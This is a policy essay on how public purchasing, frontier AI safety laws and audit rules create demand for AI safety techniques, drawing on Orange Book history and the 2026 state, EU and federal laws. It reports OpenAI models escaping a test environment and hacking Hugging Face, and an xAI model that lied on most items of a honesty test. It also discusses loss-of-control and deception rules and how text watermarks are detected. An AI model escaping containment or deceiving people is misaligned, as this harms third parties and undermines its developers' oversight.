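The largest step was from C2 to B1. In a C2 system, anyone allowed to read a file can pass on its contents. A B1 system uses mandatory access control, which compares the file's label with each user's clearance. It also stops a program from copying secret information into a file that people without clearance can read, even if the person running the program has clearance.

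Officials expected companies to start at C2, add labels to reach B1 and then build the much more secure systems in the classes above. They called B1 "training wheels". They assumed that banks, manufacturers and other private customers would also want mandatory controls, which would make the companies' investment worthwhile.

### How evaluation became a burden

Lipner says much of the work of evaluation arose because evaluators often did not share the understanding of the terms held by the people who had written the criteria. Early drafts named real products as examples for each class, but the final version left them out. Lipner gives no figures for the time or cost of an evaluation, or for the number of agencies that got exemptions from later purchasing rules.

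A draft had listed IBM's security product RACF as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 RACF received only C1. Discussion at the time centred on its lack of a safeguard against data left over from deleted files. IBM's engineers thought such a safeguard would slow the computer too much. A rival product with the safeguard passed at C2.

Other disputes concerned the wording. The criteria required control over "named objects", such as files and programs, and companies argued with evaluators about whether this covered the channels through which programs exchange messages. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. One entry, from 1988, defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security", a definition that a company could not easily plan a product around.

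Paperwork grew as well. The criteria required little documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on detailed design documents because they could not otherwise understand the systems. Companies hired people to write these documents, which satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the engineers who built the products.

### Why private customers did not follow

By 1990 companies had completed only 20 evaluations, 12 of them at C2. Just two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had reached B2 or higher. Government agencies bought few of the most secure systems. Digital Equipment, then a major computer maker, cancelled its high-security product in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of an operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a security consultancy rather than go on selling it.

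Private customers had even less use for these products. Most companies do not give every document a secrecy grade or every employee a clearance, so mandatory controls would have added work and protected little. The controls were awkward even for the military. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment, an email system with strict labels was almost unusable. Designers could make such systems practical by letting trusted programs break the rules, but each exception weakened the mathematical argument that the system was secure.

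Computing also changed faster than the criteria. Schaefer notes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the seven classes were explicitly for standalone computers. By the 1990s companies were connecting their machines to networks, which exposed them to different attacks.

The government then concentrated on its easier goal. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and officials promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Companies completed 56 evaluations between 1991 and 1998, almost three times as many as in the previous seven years. They completed 17 of these in 1994, the busiest year, two years after the deadline. Most large companies submitted their standard operating systems, so it became hard for an agency to buy an operating system without a C2 evaluation.

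This was a real change, and other customers received the same products. Features that C2 required, such as records of users' actions, are now common. Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway. That seems likely for at least some features, because any business with many users on one computer needs to control who can open which files.

In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish large numbers of flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products fared no better than unevaluated ones. The Center had evaluated only American companies' products, so other countries set up competing schemes and some companies had to go through two evaluations. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced these around 1999, but at first it still required extensive documents. In 2014 the American body that ran it concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems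 did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It switched to narrow tests of specific features.

Lipner's overall verdict is negative, though he thinks the international cooperation may yet prove valuable. He argues that the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products, and that neither public nor private customers valued the changes it wanted. The C2 results suggest a slightly more favorable conclusion, that the government could get companies to make modest changes to products they already sold but could not create demand for a different kind of product.

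### Promises to buy vaccines and carbon removal

The first large advance market commitment, launched in 2009, offered $1.5 billion for vaccines suited to low-income countries against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Five governments supplied $1.45 billion and the Gates Foundation $50 million. By 2020 the commitment had supported three vaccines. They had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank whose staff design such schemes and seek donors for them.

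People disagree about how many of those lives the commitment itself saved. Rich countries already had a pneumococcal vaccine, and large companies were well into developing newer versions by 2009. Critics therefore argue that donors paid for products the companies would have developed anyway. Supporters reply that poor countries have often waited many years for vaccines that rich countries already use, and that the guaranteed market led companies to build larger factories and deliver vaccines sooner.

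If the commitment caused the whole effect, it cost about $2,100 for each life saved. If it caused only a quarter, it cost about $8,600, which is still low compared with most health spending in rich countries. Both figures leave out what donors and governments paid for the vaccines beyond the $1.5 billion. The commitment may have been worthwhile even if it did not influence the original research, because much of the task was getting an existing product to people who lacked it. Many AI safety techniques also already exist but lack users.

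The donors did not expect private demand to replace their funding, because families in the poorest countries could not pay enough to support a market. The programme therefore needed continued public money, and suppliers mainly cared whether donors would keep their word. The World Bank held the donors' funds in trust, which made it harder for a new government to withdraw its share.

Frontier, a group of companies led by the payments firm Stripe, has applied the same idea to carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it permanently. It has now committed $1.8 billion, which shows that companies will make such promises. CGD presents this as proof that the approach works beyond health, but that depends on how many tons suppliers deliver and whether their prices fall. The $1.8 billion would pay for 3.6 million tons at $500 a ton, or 18 million tons at $100 a ton.

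Lower prices alone may not bring in other customers for carbon removal because, as with a scrubber, the person who pays for it gets almost none of the benefit. Once Frontier has spent its money, suppliers will need another group of voluntary buyers or a law that makes polluters pay. According to CGD, only a handful of advance market commitments have followed the first in 17 years, because they are expensive, take time to design and need an institution that can run them.

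### Britain's promise to buy AI chips

The British government has made a similar promise for AI hardware. Liz Kendall, the science secretary, originally offered £100 million as a "first customer" for chips that run trained AI models, if they met set performance standards. She compared the plan to the advance purchase of COVID vaccines, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. The amount rose to £150 million in June 2026. It is part of £400 million of chip purchases for a new national supercomputer, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

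The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reported that the government planned to choose suppliers in the summer of 2026, so it is too early to judge the promise by its results. The one clear strength of its design is that a supplier that meets the standard should have other customers, because private data centres also want fast, efficient chips.

The government's share of the market, however, is tiny. In *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, the UK government expects worldwide sales of AI chips to reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s. The whole commitment of a little under $200 million would be about 0.02% of that. It could still matter a great deal to a young company as a first large order and as evidence to other customers that the chip works.

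It is less clear that such a company needs the help. OLIX, a British start-up that may compete for the money, raised $220 million from investors in a single round, more than the entire commitment. The plan does not require the chips to come from companies based in Britain, according to Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding*. This widens the choice of suppliers, but part of the benefit may go abroad.

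Sovereign AI's *Procurement* describes a separate scheme that offers AI companies up to £100 million over its lifetime to solve problems set by public bodies. Either kind of contract could pay for safety work if an agency wrote that work into the specification. But few private customers would pay extra for the data-centre verification hardware that Delaney favours, so the government might remain the only buyer unless a law required the hardware.

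### When public orders change a market

The American military later tried to influence the chip industry again, with much less success. Its share of American semiconductor sales had fallen from about half in 1960 to 10% in 1979. Manufacturers designed their products for computer and consumer-goods companies, and the military struggled to get advanced chips that suited its weapons. In 1980 the Pentagon began awarding contracts for very fast military chips, and the contractors added about $300 million of their own money.

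The chips worked, but by 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving them. Managers of other weapons programmes did not want to risk their budgets on expensive, untried parts. The contractors hoped to bring prices down by selling to private customers, but the Pentagon restricted commercial use for fear that the Soviet Union would copy the technology. Intel refused from the start to take part, and by 1988 it was about to release a chip with more than a million transistors. Manufacturers had followed the military in the early 1960s because it was almost their only customer, but twenty years later they could ignore it.

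A large share of the market helps, but the Orange Book shows that what the buyer asks for matters just as much. The government promoted C2 and the higher security classes to the same companies in the same years. Nearly every major company adopted C2, which fitted products that ordinary customers already bought, but few customers anywhere bought the more secure systems. C2 was also cheaper to achieve, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a safety condition in a public AI contract will probably spread further if it improves a model that private customers use too.

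Unsteady support can undo both advantages. Since 1992 the United States has given wind farms a tax credit for the electricity they produce. The credit is a subsidy rather than a purchase, but it also creates demand that depends on politics. Congress renewed the credit for at most two or three years at a time and let it lapse five times within about a decade from 1999. Newell reports in *The Energy Innovation System* that after each lapse, companies built far fewer wind farms than in the year before.

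The benefits of early purchases can take much longer than one term of government to appear. Military orders for jet engines helped manufacturers improve gas turbines, but turbines took several decades to become efficient and reliable enough to compete in power stations. *U.S. technology and innovation policies* (Alic, Mowery and Rubin, 2003) concludes that effective programmes need protection from short-term political pressure.

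Governments should protect the funding from change more than the specification. The Apollo and Minuteman programs bought circuits in volume for several years while the circuits improved. But the Orange Book's criteria stayed focused on standalone computers long after customers had moved to networks. An agency that buys AI could sign contracts lasting several years and still revise the required safety tests whenever developers release much more capable models.

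## What AI developers did when safety laws took effect

A safety law applies to every developer within its scope, while a purchasing condition affects only companies that want the government's business. California's and the European Union's safety laws for frontier developers have been in force long enough for a first look at how developers responded. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

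### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires these large developers to:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it;
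- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results by the time they release a new model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger.

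A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also protects employees who report dangers or violations, as Latham & Watkins explains.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The governor signed it in December 2025 and its negotiated amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, and IRMI notes that private citizens cannot sue under the law. Illinois has passed a related law that adds an audit requirement.

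The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a systemic risk, which the provider must assess and reduce. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

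For a developer with €40 billion in turnover, the largest EU fine would be €1.2 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. Legislators had cut it from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. In the earlier worked example, even a single $10 million fine would have been too small to change the developer's decision.

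SB 53 mainly requires a developer to have a plan and follow it. The plan must cover ten topics, including the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights, but the law sets no minimum for any of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for both California and the EU, covers the use of outside assessors by saying that OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts, which does not oblige the company to hire anyone.

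The EU law comes closer to requiring a result, because a provider must reduce systemic risk whatever is in its plan. But developers still write the risk tiers they use to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Clauses that could create demand for a technique

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories to its *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", though they can use something less advanced if it conclusively rules out systemic risk.

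This clause could create customers for an invention without a legislature having to name it. For example, a university might show that removing dangerous biology from a model's training data works much better than filtering the model's answers. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could then ask signatories why they had not adopted the method. California's two-device rule for cars had a similar aim.

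The clause also has a weakness similar to one in the car rule. A developer that discovers an effective but expensive safeguard might have to use it once the result is public, so it has a reason to keep the result private. It would gain from publishing only if the safeguard cost its rivals more. Signatories can also argue about what the state of the art is, particularly when tests of safeguards are poor.

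An appendix to the Code requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test their models, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, which creates a more definite demand. A developer can claim an exemption by showing that a model is "similarly safe" to one that has already passed. The number of evaluations will depend on how readily the AI Office accepts such claims for small updates.

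About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". It must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

### Safety frameworks before and after 2026

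Developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 the leading companies promised governments that they would write and follow them. Because this happened before SB 53, the number of frameworks is weak evidence of the law's effect, but changes in their contents are more informative.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments through twelve revisions. Six came out before SB 53 took effect and six afterwards. The table adds up Zhu's counts for each period.

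| Change to commitments | Six revisions before 2026 | Six revisions in 2026 | 2026 without Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 113 | 117 | 106 |
| Strengthened | 32 | 45 | 32 |
| New | 52 | 121 | 64 |

New commitments more than doubled, and in 2026 the gains outnumbered the losses for the first time. However, almost half of the new commitments came from Meta, which had refused to sign the EU Code. Without Meta, losses would still slightly outnumber gains. Each commitment also counts equally, although a promise to stop training a dangerous model matters more than a promise to keep records. An AI model did the first round of classification, and only Zhu checked its work by hand.

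Zhu mainly wanted to know whether readers could find out what had changed. A change counts as silent unless the developer, in its own account of the revision, identifies the change and says whether it weakened or strengthened the commitment. The silent share went from 60% to 67%, even though SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes. That difference is too small to mean much, since only eight revisions came with any account.

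A company can justify a revision to its safety framework in general terms without listing what it dropped. For example, Google DeepMind once had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up research compared with 2020–2024 ("e.g. 2x"). It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions, but did not publish one for its largest, in February 2026.

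Outside reviewers saw little overall improvement. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026. Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, only Meta received a higher grade, while four received lower ones. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its newly added measures of safety incidents and military use may have lowered some grades. The experts found fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but few measurable thresholds and little independent auditing. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if a model became too dangerous.

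Signing the Code did not predict a good grade. xAI, which signed, fell to a failing grade. Mistral, which also signed, came last and had published no framework. It may have an unpublished one, because the Code requires signatories to send their frameworks to the AI Office.

### Separate documents for the law

The most direct response to the laws was a new kind of document written to comply with them. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it instead of using its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers that carry no binding safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped the older policy's promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds.

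OpenAI followed in May with the Frontier Governance Framework and kept its Preparedness Framework as a separate document for practices that may go beyond the law.

SB 53 may have led developers to keep their strongest commitments out of the documents that the state can enforce, since a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. The law is less likely to explain Anthropic's decision to drop the pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, pointed to competitors that were moving ahead without such limits.

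The legal documents added some content that the voluntary ones lacked. EU rules list four main dangers for developers of the most advanced models to address: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI's legal framework covers all four. Its voluntary Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, the watchdog group that published Gallagher's article. The EU rules are therefore the most likely reason that OpenAI wrote risk tiers for loss of control. However, OpenAI calls most of those tiers "exploratory" and has not yet defined any for manipulation.

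### Alleged breaches

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. An early dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February and rated as highly capable at hacking. The group argued that this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims, and that OpenAI had not fully applied them. OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI believed this model could not, but Gallagher points out that the company had no robust test for that ability.

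The later accusations concern the new legal framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and it had published assessments of the models under its Preparedness Framework.

In its legal framework, OpenAI says it reviews the risk tiers when deciding whether a model is safe enough, but it does not plainly promise to publish them. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of the assessments it carries out under its framework, with the results. OpenAI may therefore have broken the disclosure rule if it assigned tiers without publishing them, or its own framework if it never assigned them.

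Gallagher describes similar disputes at other companies. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first said its tests of the older model still applied, then said it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety report.

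In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to programming models. The conflict was obvious because xAI had set a numerical limit. OpenAI and Google had made vaguer promises and could offer plausible readings of them. This difference gives a developer's lawyers a reason to keep numerical limits out of a binding framework.

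A campaigning group made these accusations, and a court might reject some of them. They still show that published frameworks make certain failures easier to detect, because an outsider only had to compare two public documents. In the earlier model, publication raises q, the chance of detection, much more for a missing report than for a badly run test, because an outsider would have to repeat the test to find the fault.

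### Outside evaluation and security

The evidence shows little change in outside evaluation around the time SB 53 took effect. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) complained that external evaluators were not truly independent. The 2026 edition found that almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and that developers paid some evaluators. OpenAI had the strongest record on external testing, but completed some of it only after its own staff had been using the model widely.

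Security improved more visibly, though the timing suggests that a security incident prompted this rather than the laws. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Soon afterwards OpenAI judged that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. It paused some work on Astra until it had stronger controls, and said this brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Fortune, 2026).

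SB 53 had required OpenAI to have a security plan since January, but the company added these controls only after the break-in, so the break-in is the more likely cause. However, the EU's power to impose fines also took effect on 2 August, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each influenced the company. Information about the new controls' cost and effectiveness comes from OpenAI's own description.

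Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the Californian law did not cover the break-in. Legislators had narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and loss of control over a model now counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer is also reportable, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

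In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If a company has already paid for better security, it benefits from a law that makes its competitors pay too. Incidents may therefore increase demand in two steps, first at the company involved and then, if legislators respond, at its competitors.

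The EU's influence is harder to observe because much of it happens in private. The European Commission says the AI Office has held technical discussions with developers about their risk management since 2025. When the office's enforcement powers began, an official told Tech Policy Press that it meant to continue a "constructive dialogue". A European association of small technology companies criticised the office's silence about the July break-in. Private talks may have changed how developers test their models, but outsiders can't know without seeing those tests.

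### Watermarks and labels

Rules on AI-generated content come closer than the frontier laws to requiring a particular technique. They should also be easier to evaluate, because a researcher can check an image for a mark without access to the company that made it.

The simplest mark is metadata, a note in the file that records which system made it. Metadata is very easy to add, but it is lost when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark is part of the content. In an image, it can be a faint pattern across the pixels that people do not notice but a detection program can find even after some editing.

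Watermarks for text work by influencing the choice of words. In one common design, the system uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide its vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and then slightly favours green words. A reader sees ordinary prose. A detector that has the key counts the green words, G, in a passage of T words and calculates:

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

The result, z, measures how far the count of green words exceeds the half expected by chance. If 140 words out of 200 are green, z is about 5.7, and unmarked text would have that many or more less than once in 100 million passages. If someone rewrites half the passage, the count falls to about 120, which unmarked text would reach about once in 350 passages. A school that used that threshold to check thousands of essays would accuse some innocent students. Watermarks are even harder to detect reliably in very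 short texts, because 14 or more green words out of 20 occur by chance about 6% of the time.

China has required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content since September 2025, and encourages watermarks. California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden marks and a free detection tool from image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. Legislators postponed its start from January to August 2026. In the EU, deepfakes must now carry a label and AI-generated content a machine-readable mark, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

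More than 180 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking, about seven times as many as first signed the code for general-purpose models. This may be partly because marking is cheap and rarely delays a product, but the marking rules also cover many more companies. Signatories have promised to follow the code, but the number of signatures does not show how many images carry a mark that survives editing.

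Some adoption also came before the mandates. Google introduced its SynthID watermark in 2023, and the 2026 AI Safety Index praises the company's watermarking. To measure what the laws added, researchers could test the same generators before and after each law took effect. They could also compare companies just above California's threshold of a million users with those just below it.

A legal duty to mark content creates little demand for better watermarks if metadata is enough to satisfy it, just as the rule requiring scrubbers to remove 90% of sulphur gave power stations no reason to remove more. Users who run open-weight models privately can also often delete the code that adds the mark. A mandate could therefore lead most commercial services to mark their content and still miss many of the people who most want to deceive.

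### Whether such laws freeze current practice

Opponents of detailed AI rules argue that such rules would lock in methods that may soon stop working. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies and delay may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies choose their methods while collecting evidence for later laws. Dean Ball, an adviser on *Trust but Verify* who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that AI changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards.

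This is a good argument against writing today's tests into law. SB 53 largely avoids that problem, but it allows developers to lower their own standards, as several have done. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, the state proposals that passed were modest and mirrored what the industry already did, while stricter ones failed. Such laws can make a reluctant company catch up with common practice, but they give the leading developers little reason to adopt anything new.

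Gallagher suggests that governments could set the results they want and license private bodies to work out the methods. The EU's "state of the art" clause is another solution, because its requirements rise as techniques improve. California must also review its law every year from 2027, but the review covers only which models and companies the law applies to. Legislators would have to pass another law to set minimum standards for the frameworks.

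## Audit requirements and the market for outside assessors

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but doesn't require it to hire any. An audit requirement does, so it directly creates demand for assessors. A developer that skips the audit is also easy to detect, because an inspector only has to ask for the report. In the earlier model, q, the chance of detection, is therefore close to 1.

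An audit is itself a safety technique, so a law that requires audits should increase the use of at least one such technique. It is harder to predict whether the audits will be good and whether developers will change anything else because of them.

### State laws

Illinois passed the first such law, SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. From 2028, it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Auditors have about eighteen months to hire and train people before then, and there is no evidence yet of whom developers will choose or how much they will pay. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, counts the Illinois law among the state measures that Congress should build on. She is a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts and a sponsor of the main federal bill.

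In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits that companies need to comply with state law. These rules could help buyers recognise a competent auditor, but they do not appear to require any developer to buy an audit.

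OpenAI supported both California laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was setting its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing. Auditors could face the same extra costs as the computer makers that had to pass both the Orange Book and a foreign evaluation scheme.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The main federal proposal, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create both demand for outside assessors and a system for licensing them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as California's law does, and classifies developers by their finances over the previous 36 months. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on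 AI development. A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

The spending test covers some developers that SB 53 does not. A well-funded laboratory with few sales could count as large under the federal bill, whereas most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The government could later raise the federal thresholds but not lower them, so developers that learn to train dangerous models cheaply might escape the audits.

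Large developers would need a compliance audit. Very large ones would also need continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal licence.

| | Compliance audit | Assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has the developer followed its own safety framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate against catastrophic risk? |
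| Who may do it | A competent third party with no financial ties to the developer beyond its fee | An organisation with a licence from the Commerce Department |
| Frequency | Once a year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Start | One year after the law passes | One year after the first licence for an IVO that is able to take on a client |

Both kinds of assessor would have a right of access to the records, staff and systems they need. The developer could impose security precautions, such as requiring compliance auditors to read documents on its premises. An IVO would also examine models that the developer uses only internally.

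After an IVO finishes a report, the bill sets this timetable:

1. The IVO sends the report to the developer and the government at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will respond to any recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

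If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model. The summary of the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting rules. The same maximum applies to a very large developer that fails to hire an IVO. Refusing would almost certainly cost far more than an assessment, so nearly every developer within the bill's scope would hire one.

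### Waiting for the first licence

The federal bill would tie the start date for assessments to the licensing of the first IVO, much as California's old rule for car exhausts took effect only after the state had approved two devices. Once one IVO had a licence, every very large developer would have a year to find an assessor, even if that IVO had room for only one client and the rest had to look elsewhere.

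Carmakers delayed the Californian rule by holding back their own devices. AI developers cannot hold back an independent verification organization (IVO), because an IVO has to be independent of the industry. But teams learn to assess frontier developers mainly by working inside them, and developers decide whom to let in. If all developers refused access until the law required it, teams applying to become IVOs would have trouble showing that their methods work.

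The licensing standard could also cause delay. The government would have to find that every part of an applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses are acceptably safe. No assessor can guarantee that, since the developer decides what to fix. A lenient official might license almost anyone, but a strict one might license nobody, and the bill has no fallback date on which the duty would start anyway.

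Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs have licences, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out. This would give Congress early warning of a shortage, but nothing in the bill would automatically correct one.

The bill has made little progress since July. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September. Kelley also reported that, after OpenAI's systems hacked Hugging Face, Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass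 by early January 2027.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges strong AI legislation much more likely since the Democrats won the midterm elections. Trahan is already preparing a tougher version, which would give assessors "embedded access" to the largest developers.

### Anthropic's draft and the cheapest audit

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would also require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, as IVOs would under the FRONTIER Act.

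Under Anthropic's AI bill, evaluators would not need a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that they could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, of the legal think tank LawAI, expects auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

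A hypothetical example supports his concern. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of a serious hidden fault, and fixing it would cost the developer $200 million in delay. A thorough auditor charges $10 million and finds 80% of such faults. A lenient one charges $1 million and finds 10%. Including delay, the thorough audit costs the developer $42 million on average and the lenient one $5 million. Only $9 million of the difference is the fee, so a subsidy covering the extra fee would still leave the lenient audit much less expensive.

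The developer would choose the thorough auditor only if an undiscovered fault would cost the developer more than about $264 million, for example in lost customers. A fault that customers would notice may cost that much, but a rare catastrophe that mostly harms other people is less likely to.

Anthropic has answered only part of the criticism. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested future proposals would deal with some of the other problems. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and AI systems that do AI research.

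Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including the Illinois audit requirement. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents this as a way to avoid a patchwork of rules. The Illinois requirement could therefore disappear before the first audit. But an auditing firm would probably lose less than the makers of dry scrubbers did when Congress passed a different law from the one they expected, because either federal bill would also require outside assessments.

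### Regulatory markets

The idea behind these schemes comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments specify the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. A regulator that found a cheaper or more accurate way to check a model would win clients, so competition would improve methods faster than a government department could.

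Clark's company has now circulated a bill that omits the scheme's licence, which was meant to stop regulators from competing on leniency. A licence can do this only if the government can tell good regulators from bad ones. Catastrophes are too rare to serve as a measure, so the government would have to repeat some of the regulators' tests or look for faults they had missed.

How the government pays private regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways to do this using evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy whoever is doing best. A bounty pays the regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A vigilance payment goes to the regulator every time, unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

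Paying regulators bounties for catching unsafe developers can defeat its own purpose. Suppose careful work costs a regulator $2 million a year, and developers behave safely only when they know that their regulator is careful. A careful regulator then catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses $2 million, while a careless one also catches nobody but breaks even. Regulators therefore stop doing careful work, and developers go back to behaving unsafely.

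With a vigilance payment of $10 million, a careful regulator earns $8 million. A careless one keeps the full $10 million only if the government fails to notice what it missed, so careful work pays better if the government notices more than 20% of the time. But if every developer always behaved safely, the government would have nothing to notice, and careless regulators would earn more than careful ones. The government might then have to plant faults to test the regulators.

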